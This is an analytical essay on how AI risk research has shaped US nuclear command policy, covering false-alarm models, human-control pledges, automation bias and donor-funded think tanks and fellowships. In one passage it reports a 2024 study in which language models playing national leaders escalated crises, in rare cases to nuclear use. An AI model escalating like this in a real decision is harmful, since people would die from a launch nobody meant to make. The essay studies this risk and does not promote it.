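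In 1960, early warning systems reported with "99.9% certainty" that long-range Russian missiles were on their way. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, which draws on GCRI's list, notes that officers eventually worked out that the rising moon had caused the alarm. An error like this can start a war only if people believe the false alarm and then launch. Multiplying the number of false alarms a year by the probability of each of those two steps gives the expected number of mistaken launches a year.

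The table applies this to AI. All the numbers in it are invented, and none of them comes from GCRI.

| Invented case | Serious false alarms a year | Chance that people believe one | Chance that they then launch | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| AI removes errors and helps officers check the rest | 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4,000 years |
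| AI removes errors, but officers stop doubting it | 1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 years |
| AI adds new sources of error and leaves less time to decide | 4 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 125 years |

In the third case, the warning system produces half as many false alarms, but the risk doubles because officers trust it too much. Someone who asked only whether the AI made fewer mistakes would have approved it. AI could also raise the last term through the second-strike problem, since leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive an attack have more reason to fire immediately.

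Small annual rates also add up. If mistaken launches happen on average once in 1,000 years, the chance of at least one within 50 years is about 5 per cent. At once in 125 years, it is about 33 per cent. Baum and colleagues therefore stress the difference between a rate and a probability. Their model also shows that a false alarm is far more dangerous in a crisis than on a quiet day, a difference the table leaves out by giving a single average.

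GCRI did not estimate the real probabilities because that would have required knowing how close each of the 60 incidents came to war. Some experts believe that many came quite close, while at least one believes that none since 1945 did. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is more hopeful that such estimates can help governments manage escalation. Even without real numbers, officials can use GCRI's model to identify which questions to ask about a new warning system.

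### A formula for several dangers

The Federation of American Scientists has tried to extend security analysis from nuclear weapons to AI more broadly. Over 18 months it worked with the Future of Life Institute on meetings about AI and nuclear risk, biosecurity, cyber security and military integration. The institute paid for the first nuclear meeting on record, held in February 2025 and described in the federation's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable held in February 2026.

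The series ended with *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists. The federation released it at a gala for more than 200 people at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where the hosts gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. The report uses the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat covers the actors who might cause harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the resulting damage.

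These terms have no units, unlike those in GCRI's model, so nobody can multiply them. The formula works more as a checklist, though it still shows that reducing any term reduces the whole risk. For example, if the government cannot stop an adversary from getting a capable model, it can still repair the systems the adversary would attack. Loss of control fits the formula less neatly, as the federation acknowledges, because weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that could create the threat.

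The federation also asked policymakers to examine the assumptions behind any proposal. They should ask whether it treats people or AI systems as the relevant actors, what evidence would count against it, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. These questions are probably more useful than the formula. A nuclear specialist and an AI researcher who disagree about loss of control could at least use them to identify where their views differ.

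### Rules for machines that meet at sea

The most widely borrowed nuclear idea is the confidence-building measure. Horowitz explained its appeal at the CNAS event in March 2021. He doubted that formal arms control would work for a general-purpose technology, remarking that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity", but he thought that transparency and rules of the road could still lower the risk. Kerstin Vignard of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who also spoke at the event, saw little prospect of binding rules at the United Nations on military AI or any other kind of disarmament (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021).

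Such measures depend on rivals sharing a fear. CNAS (2021) found some evidence of a shared fear, because Chinese scholars had written about a battlefield "singularity" and Americans about "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to control. But few people had worked out what the NSCAI's suggested agreement on autonomous incidents would contain.

Donors concerned with catastrophic risk paid for that work. In 2023, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" was feasible. On Founders Pledge's advice, a fund run by the German organisation Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for a workshop to test the ideas. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the workshop brought together current and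 former officials from the Defense and State departments, military officers, diplomats and staff from AI companies.

CNAS had given the participants a draft that examined in legal detail the rules the United States and China agreed in 2014 for encounters between their military vessels. The definition of a vessel relied on two other international documents and seemed to leave out ships without crews, so the agreement might not apply to the machines most likely to cause the next incident. CNAS proposed covering all uncrewed systems, because whether a drone is autonomous or remotely piloted depends on its software, which a rival cannot inspect from a distance. Arms control specialists think this way about verification, and the approach works here because anyone can see whether a ship has a crew.

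The participants then played through a 2030 crisis in the South China Sea that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution had designed. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, both superpowers in the exercise deployed large forces of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. Different groups imagined the crisis with different confidence-building measures in place. At the end, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before, and the representative of Founders Pledge agreed.

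That was a funder's view of its own grant, and the workshop's confidentiality rules make it hard to check. The comment is better evidence that the subject was neglected than that the workshop had an effect. Founders Pledge accepted that the ideas would make a difference only if governments implemented them. It had chosen military AI partly because it expected officials to find the topic easier to act on than AI safety in general.

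### The atomic scientists

Physicists began warning governments about the bomb before it existed. Leó Szilárd, who foresaw the danger earlier than most, alerted policymakers and tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, cites a study by Katja Grace, who thought Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best. The letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted for Albert Einstein in 1939 helped start an American bomb programme, which shows that a government warned about a powerful technology may decide to build it.

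After the war, scientists who had worked on the bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to keep informing the public and officials. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences let scientists from both sides of the Cold War discuss arms control in private. These are the obvious models for researchers who want to brief Congress or meet Chinese colleagues. But the physicists had built the weapon and governments had few other people to ask about it, whereas most of the AI risk researchers who came to Washington in 2018 had not built the systems they were warning about.

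The boldest proposals of the period failed. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt, and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and then the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed that countries hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz cites a study in which Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet refusal to a belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later because by then the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapon from spreading. If they are right, Chinese leaders are unlikely to see an AI proposal that preserves an American lead as fair.

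Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, take some encouragement from the same failures. They observe that between 1944 and 1951 statesmen seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A shock can therefore make radical proposals respectable for a while, so it helps to have them ready.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments made the bomb, but companies are leading AI development, so diplomats could sign an agreement that the people building AI had never accepted. A warhead needs rare material and large factories, while anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons add that experts still disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas few people ever disputed the effects of a hydrogen bomb.

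Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. In her view, it provides language for describing strategic problems, helps identify policies that would fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not very similar. Her conclusion is persuasive but limited by her sample. She selected works meant to draw lessons from the nuclear age and left out discussions of the analogy that did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so the sample was likely to include people who found the comparison helpful.

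Verification is the difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters most for treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They measured neutrons from the warheads, which both sides could accept as evidence. No instrument can show an inspector what an AI system will do. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their results, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts, let alone a suspicious rival.

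Controlling hardware offers a partial solution to this problem. At RAND's San Francisco workshop in 2017, some AI researchers suggested that governments might control AI through specialised chips, because only a few factories made them, but many other participants were sceptical. The idea has since become common, and several proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. In principle, inspectors can count chips. They could then estimate how much computing power a country had, but not whether it was training a weapon, a chatbot or a weather model.

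Nuclear arms control is also in poor condition, which weakens it as a model. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. They still present arms control as proof that rivals can make verifiable agreements, and it did limit missiles and warheads for decades. They rely on nuclear weapons alone because they think several comparisons would fragment their argument. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had earlier drawn lessons for AI from biotechnology, global warming and asteroids as well as nuclear weapons, which seems wiser. Biotechnology, for instance, resembles AI in that someone could misuse peaceful research.

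### Do the two groups know enough about each other's subject?

RAND's workshops give some evidence that nuclear specialists could not judge technical claims about AI in 2017. The officials and analysts in Arlington reached no consensus on whether fake data could defeat AI tracking, and Geist and Lohn suspected that most of them did not know the technical details. Only five of the 15 people there specialised in AI, and most of those five worked on policy. How much AI threatens the second strike depends largely on whether fake data can defeat AI tracking, so a nuclear specialist who cannot judge that claim may give officials a confident but wrong answer.

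Some nuclear specialists have since learned more about AI risk. One staff member at the Federation of American Scientists, who had started out in nuclear non-proliferation, wrote that the 18-month series had shifted their view of existential risk from a focus on nuclear weapons to a concern with how AI multiplies several dangers. This is one person's account of a project their employer ran, but it does show that nuclear specialists can learn from work on AI risk as well as contribute to it.

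Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, addressed the opposite gap in a paper for a machine learning conference. They think AI researchers concentrate on superintelligence and neglect the military systems that countries are adopting now. They want those researchers to take a leading role in arms control because someone has to invent the tests a treaty would need. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues showed some escalation, occasionally sudden and in rare cases nuclear. Those models are now old, and simulated crises differ from real government decisions, but nuclear specialists would have struggled to run the experiment on their own.

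However, researchers cannot judge from technical skill alone what a rival government will accept. At the CNAS workshop, people who had recently taken part in unofficial talks with the Chinese supplied that knowledge, and others who knew the American bureaucracy explained which measures it might adopt. AI researchers could design a good test of an autonomous ship that neither navy would let the other use.

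## How did human control of nuclear weapons become US policy on AI?

AI risk researchers and American officials both think a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they agree on this more fully than on almost anything else about AI. Officials held that view before most of the outreach about it, though outsiders may have helped get it into law. Some outsiders have also worked on a harder problem that the pledge of human control leaves open, which is how far AI should shape what a president believes is happening.

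### A general who had already said no

As recently as August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published an article in *War on the Rocks*, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", arguing for automated nuclear launch. The name comes from a Soviet system, also called Perimeter, that would order a launch automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still operational. According to the summary in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), the article argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI-equipped weapons had left American leaders so little time to respond that AI should control the launch button.

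Other specialists objected quickly. O'Brien's *Whither Skynet* (2019) replied in the same magazine on 11 September that the idea should remain "a dead issue". Two weeks later, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a conference at Georgetown University that he had read the proposal. His immediate answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). His job was to spread AI through the armed forces, and he said nobody was keener to do it, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control.

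His statement had less authority than his rank suggests, because his centre played no part in modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and he was only giving an opinion. He called nuclear use "the ultimate human decision", but he also said that the technology was immature and needed a lot of testing, which leaves open what he would have said about technology that passed the tests. He disliked the term "arms control" for AI, which he saw as largely commercial, and preferred international rules and norms. Most of the later commitments took that looser form.

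Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk were present when Shanahan said this. The newly established Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) co-hosted the conference (CSET 2019). Its director, Jason Matheny, was the NSCAI commissioner closest to catastrophic risk research, and CSET lists him on the same panel as Shanahan and Michael Horowitz. But Shanahan was responding to other defence specialists, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that his hosts had changed his mind.

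### The wording, from 2022 to 2026

The year after the NSCAI recommended a public pledge of human control, the U.S. Department of Defense made one in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy. The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

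The United States, Britain and France made nearly the same promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article he wrote after retiring, noted that the working paper did not mention AI. The working paper described human control as "long-standing policy", so the three governments were not claiming to have changed their policy.

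The State Department then tried to win wider support for the principle. The first version of its political declaration on the military use of AI, from February 2023, listed human control of nuclear decisions among the best practices for governments. The final version, from that November, does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan recorded the deletion without explaining it. Removing the sentence may have made the declaration easier for some governments to endorse. If so, the principle was less widely accepted than it appeared.

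Some members of Congress wanted to prohibit autonomous nuclear launches. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, led the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, which would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The ban would also have covered systems that select nuclear targets, according to AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws and bills. AIP (2023), the American Institute of Physics, reported that the House version had five Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors. The bill expired without becoming law.

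Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, and the White House reported that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had hoped to get this kind of promise from China.

A month later, in the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the provision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated it as the policy that Biden and Xi had just agreed on. The provision is much weaker than the 2023 bill because it forbids nothing, withholds no money and requires no reports from the Pentagon.

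The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that as well in S. 4656 (2026), which she introduced eight days earlier.

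The draft then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. In July, a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Democratic leader objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. The House passed its own version that month. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described members as still pushing for additions to the year-end defence bill, so the prohibition was not yet law.

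| Text | Decision to launch | Information and advice behind the decision | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A person takes part | A person takes part in all critical actions | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| Lieu and Markey's bill, 2023 | No federal money for launch without meaningful human control | The same limit on selecting targets | Never became law |
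| Political declaration, final version, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Voluntary |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned | Nonbinding |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Positive human actions in carrying it out | AI should not compromise the validation of orders | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | AI prohibited | No ban on AI for nuclear targeting | Not law by 1 December 2026 |

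The nuclear commitment has narrowed as it has come closer to being enforceable. In 2022 the administration promised to keep humans involved in informing the President as well as in the launch itself, but it could drop that promise at any time. The Senate committee's ban would bind the Pentagon, but on nuclear weapons it covers only the final decision.

### What a person in the loop may not know

A president deciding whether to launch relies on warnings, intelligence and options that other people and machines have prepared. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. A ban on automated launch decisions still allows the military to use AI for most of the managing, planning and monitoring.

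Suppose satellites detect what might be missile launches. One program classifies the heat signatures. Another combines them with radar tracks and intelligence reports, a step known as data fusion, and a planning aid then ranks the possible responses. An officer reviews each result and the President gives any order, so there is a person in the loop throughout. But if the first program mistakes a test rocket for an attack, the second will treat the mistake as evidence, and the planning aid will suggest responses to an attack that is not happening. Shanahan uses the term "cascading effects" for errors that spread between connected systems in this way.

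The officers are supposed to catch such errors, but people tend to trust machines too much, which is known as automation bias. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the information is ambiguous. If the United States planned to fire before incoming missiles landed, its leaders might have only minutes to decide. An officer with two minutes to spare would need a very good reason to overrule a system that had been right for years.

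The 2022 wording seems to address this because it covers actions critical to informing a president, but it guarantees only that a person will be involved, not that the person can realistically disagree. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), three advocacy groups proposed a stricter test for lethal weapons in general. A human operator would have to approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", and could not be reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's advice. The letter does not mention nuclear weapons, but its test would suit a warning officer better than the phrase "in the loop".

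It is also hard to say where the nuclear system ends. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements, and the summary might influence another office's nuclear assessment. Its readers might never learn that AI had contributed to it. A rival could also exploit these channels with faked video of a political leader or disinformation aimed at the warning indicators.

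Shanahan's most practical suggestion is to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would at least show decision-makers which claims to question. But it would do little to reduce automation bias, since a reader may know that a machine wrote something and still trust it.

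### The military case for using AI anyway

The argument for using AI in warning and planning starts from the same shortage of time that led Lowther and McGiffin to propose a dead hand. If software can sort sensor data faster, officers have more time to check the result and a president has more time to think. More consistent detection might also filter out false alarms. The false alarm of 1960 showed that keeping AI out would not make the existing system safe.

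Congress accepted much of this argument. Section 1638 opens by describing opportunities to secure strategic communications and early warning networks, plan more efficiently to reduce collateral damage, and model how ageing weapons in the stockpile would perform. Much of NC3 dates from the Cold War, and by 2019 the Pentagon was beginning a multibillion-dollar replacement, so engineers were going to choose new software regardless of anyone's views on AI.

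General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan quotes this approvingly as the kind of public assurance leaders should give. Yet he argues in the same article that significantly speeding up nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. He also saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. These claims are compatible only if AI can accelerate a decision while remaining outside the formal procedure for making it, a distinction that a president might not notice in a crisis.

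Shanahan thinks AI could be very useful, with little risk, in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. He objects to adopting it in warning, intelligence and planning before anyone has studied how those systems affect one another. He recommends exercises and wargames, but concedes that no current simulation captures how the whole nuclear enterprise would behave in a real crisis.

The Pentagon's general policy on AI, by contrast, has favored rapid adoption. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum in June ordered the department and the intelligence agencies to ensure they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. *The NDAA* does not connect either document with nuclear forces, but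 rapid adoption across the department is how AI would reach the intelligence and planning offices that Shanahan is worried about.

### Specialists in the systems behind the decision

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that brings together technologists and security officials, was already working on AI in nuclear command in 2019. That November, six weeks after Shanahan spoke at Georgetown, *War on the Rocks* published Reiner and Wehsener's *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019). The institute describes the article as the case for a nuanced discussion. As the title suggests, they were not simply campaigning to keep AI out of nuclear command.

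That position suits the institute's NC3 project, which deals with the systems behind a launch decision. Officials who run a modernisation programme are unlikely to spend much time with someone who opposes modernisation, but they may listen to someone who can tell them which uses of AI would help and which would make a false warning more convincing. A group that depends on such access may avoid recommending outright prohibitions, even where it thinks they are needed.

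In 2026 the institute added a training programme for mid-career officials. They are a sensible audience because, although presidents and senior generals make the pledges, people lower down tend to write the requirements for new software, plan the tests and design the exercises. A trained official might ask whether two warnings that appear to confirm each other come from programs built on the same model. The programme's existence is not evidence that anyone asks such questions. A new test requirement, or an exercise in which officers had to notice that their AI was wrong, would be better evidence.

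The Nuclear Threat Initiative had earlier taken a different approach to the same systems by championing an independent review of nuclear safeguards. The review covers false warnings and mistakes as well as deliberate misuse. The group's co-chair, Moniz, welcomed the 2022 posture review's plan to commission the study, and said that cyber and other advanced technologies had increased these dangers. Such a study may be more useful than another pledge about launch decisions because it requires someone to examine the equipment.

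### Who persuaded whom?

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, makes the most specific claim of outside influence. It writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA, Ensuring Human Control* that it helped develop key aspects of Section 1638 with the offices of both armed services committees. It led a coalition that included AI safety researchers, arms control experts, and former officials from the Pentagon and the National Security Council. It names Markey, Lieu, and Representative Sara Jacobs as its champions in Congress.

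This account is far more detailed than what the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute said about its conversations with congressional staff in 2018, and a journalist could check it with the offices concerned. But the account is Encode's own, and the group does not say which words it proposed. Encode also called the provision the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command, although the 2022 posture review already applied to any machine that might replace a person there. *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, from the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, also overstates the result. It describes the section as keeping nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the failed 2023 bill that is not in the enacted text.

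The ban proposed in 2026 seems instead to have arisen from a dispute over contracts. The Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) presented as a response to Pentagon attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes the same connection in its headline. The legislation combines the nuclear clause with rules on surveillance and conventional weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had written to the committees a week before the Senate committee finished its draft. The senators kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the groups had criticised as undefined, but added requirements for supervision, manual control and ways to shut a system down.

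On the narrow question of whether a machine may order a launch, officials appear to have already held the researchers' view. Shanahan rejected the idea in 2019, and both the NSCAI and the three governments at the United Nations described human control as existing policy. None of the accounts identifies an official who favoured automated launch and then changed position after hearing from researchers. The statement by Biden and Xi is better described as convergence than as researchers' influence, since neither leader needed AI risk researchers to persuade him to keep control of his own arsenal.

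Outsiders probably made more difference to the form of the commitment. If Encode's account is right, its coalition helped put into statute a principle that had depended on each administration's policy, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. The achievement is modest because the section requires so little. The Pentagon also gave up nothing it wanted by promising that a person would order any launch. Limits on AI in warning and planning would be a much better test of persuasion, because they could deprive nuclear commanders of tools that Cotton has said they intend to use.

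## How do think tanks, fellowships and appointments carry AI risk research into government?

Donors worried about catastrophic risk have paid to employ and train the people whom officials consult and sometimes hire. This approach is slower than writing to Congress as a coalition, whose members the officials may never have met. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could cause human extinction.

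### From a grant to a government desk

A donor first funds a research centre or one person's salary. The centre's analysts publish studies, brief the officials who read them and learn what those officials need. Some analysts then join the government, where an adviser can shape how options are presented, a congressional aide can draft a bill, and a senior appointee can make policy decisions. Some later return to a think tank and advise their successors.

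In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that he had managed research on AI and biosecurity at IARPA, which funds intelligence research, and had then worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office. By the time he testified, he had moved to RAND, a think tank, where he was proposing rules to people in jobs like the one he had just left.

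The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes such moves easier by letting universities and non-profits lend staff to federal agencies while still paying them. Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a project on AI and cyber security at CSET, the Georgetown University think tank, joined the Biden White House this way. According to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost of his salary, although the university that paid him had a large outside donor.

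In other cases the outside organisation pays for the loaned staff itself. Senator Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to this in 2024 in letters to several agencies, which Axios obtained. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he pointed out that agencies do not have to report these staff loans to the government's central personnel office. This makes the loans hard for anyone outside an agency to count.

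Agencies accept borrowed staff because they have few experts of their own. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies more than 100 tasks, many with deadlines of a few months, but by the following April the government had hired only 150 people into AI roles. In his letter, Cruz asked who had done the work, but the figures also give some idea of the shortage of experts.

Officials who do know the subject have little time to work on it. Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House before he ran RAND, told Jordan Schneider in the interview *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy* that White House staff suffered from a "tyranny of the immediate", in which urgent problems crowded out more important ones. A busy official is likely to welcome a proposal that others have already worked out in detail.

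### Where the money went

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew wider attention to many of the grants in October 2023. The table adds figures from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* and from two of the donor's announcements, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) and Open Philanthropy (2024). Good Ventures is another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna. The table is not complete.

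| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Founding the centre |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | The fellowship that became Horizon's | Nearly $3 million | First class of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology, under the donor's AI risk programme |
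| 2023 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million, from Good Ventures | Support for the institute |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |

CSET's $97 million is almost 700 times what the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had to spend in 2018, when it was talking to congressional staff. The money came almost entirely from one donor and paid for a new institution inside an established university, a short drive from the Capitol. RAND, by contrast, was already large and respected, and managed four research centres for the federal government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $28.5 million in four gifts, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. When it announced the last gift, it said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

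CNAS had a broader range of donors. Open Philanthropy gave it several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work. Scharre's ideas on autonomous weapons appear in the NSCAI's final report, and he later argued that the government should license advanced AI. CNAS says that it does not lobby and that it names all its donors on its website every year.

### One career

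Matheny has worked in existential risk research, think tanks and government. He studied existential risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then joined IARPA in 2009 and rose from programme manager to director. In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET while also serving as an NSCAI commissioner. He moved to the Biden White House in March 2021, where he led policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the science office. He took over RAND in July 2022, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which the House received when he testified.

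Matheny's colleagues moved along similar paths. He brought Buchanan from CSET to the White House, and Alstott worked alongside him there before both went to RAND. Remco Zwetsloot left CSET to co-found Horizon, and Matheny sat for a time on its advisory board. A small field would produce this pattern even without a plan. In 2021 few people knew both machine learning and the workings of the National Security Council, and Matheny, who had run two of the places that employed them, would naturally hire people he knew.

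In September 2023 Matheny also became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the AI company Anthropic. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the post for conflicts of interest and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". RAND's answer addresses personal profit, but leaves open whether the head of a government research contractor should help oversee a company whose regulation he discusses with Congress, as Matheny did that year.

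### What the analysts tell officials

The best-known early example of this work is *Technology Roulette*, which CNAS published in 2018. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, wrote it for readers who wanted American forces to have better technology than anyone else. Danzig accepted their reasons but argued that superiority would not bring security. New systems in AI and biology are complex and opaque, and they interact in ways their designers have not foreseen. He therefore expected accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage, and thought the American military would sometimes lose control of what it had made.

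Danzig also argued that even if an American laboratory stays years ahead of a rival, its lead gives no protection against a pathogen or computer virus that the rival releases by accident. A large lead could make such an accident more likely, since a country in a hurry to catch up may do less testing. He concluded that governments, including adversaries, should share controls, report accidents to one another and plan together for emergencies. A Pentagon official could accept all of this without any opinion about superintelligence, which probably helps explain why the Future of Life Institute and its partners quoted Danzig to the NSCAI two years later.

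By 2024 CNAS was writing directly about AI catastrophes. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argued that national security officials were overlooking such catastrophes because public debate had split between bias in existing systems and the possible extinction of humanity. They focused on the disasters in between. They sorted the sources of danger into the new capabilities AI gives people, the technical difficulty of making it safe, its use inside complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and countries develop it. The last category matters for policy because a government can change those conditions, for example by reducing what a developer loses by delaying a release.

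In November 2025, CNAS turned from the dangers to the government's readiness. It called the management of AI risk "a public problem in private hands" and organised its advice to Washington around situational awareness (knowing what the most advanced systems can do), policy agility (changing policy quickly when that changes) and incident response (coping when something goes wrong). Danzig had worried mainly about technologies that armed forces would adopt, but seven years later CNAS was worried about technology that companies controlled and the government struggled to follow.

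RAND's published work has moved in the same direction. Its nuclear researchers set superintelligence aside in 2018. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) included loss of human control among the harms they wanted to prevent, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They consulted 24 American experts through a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. Open Philanthropy's gifts may have contributed to this change, but AI systems also became far more capable in the meantime.

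### The fellows

Fellowships put people into government who might not otherwise have worked there. Open Philanthropy listed 15 people in its first class of technology policy fellows, who started work in Washington in the summer of 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Although the programme was aimed at government, ten of the 15 started at think tanks, with three at executive agencies and two in Congress. The class cost nearly $3 million, or a little under $200,000 per fellow.

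Max Katz, a physicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and supported the Senate AI Caucus. A year later Heinrich was one of three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had put in charge of AI legislation. Jess Rogers, a nonproliferation lawyer, went to the Pentagon's policy office as a biosecurity fellow. Open Philanthropy told Politico that it had played no active part in screening or placing the fellows.

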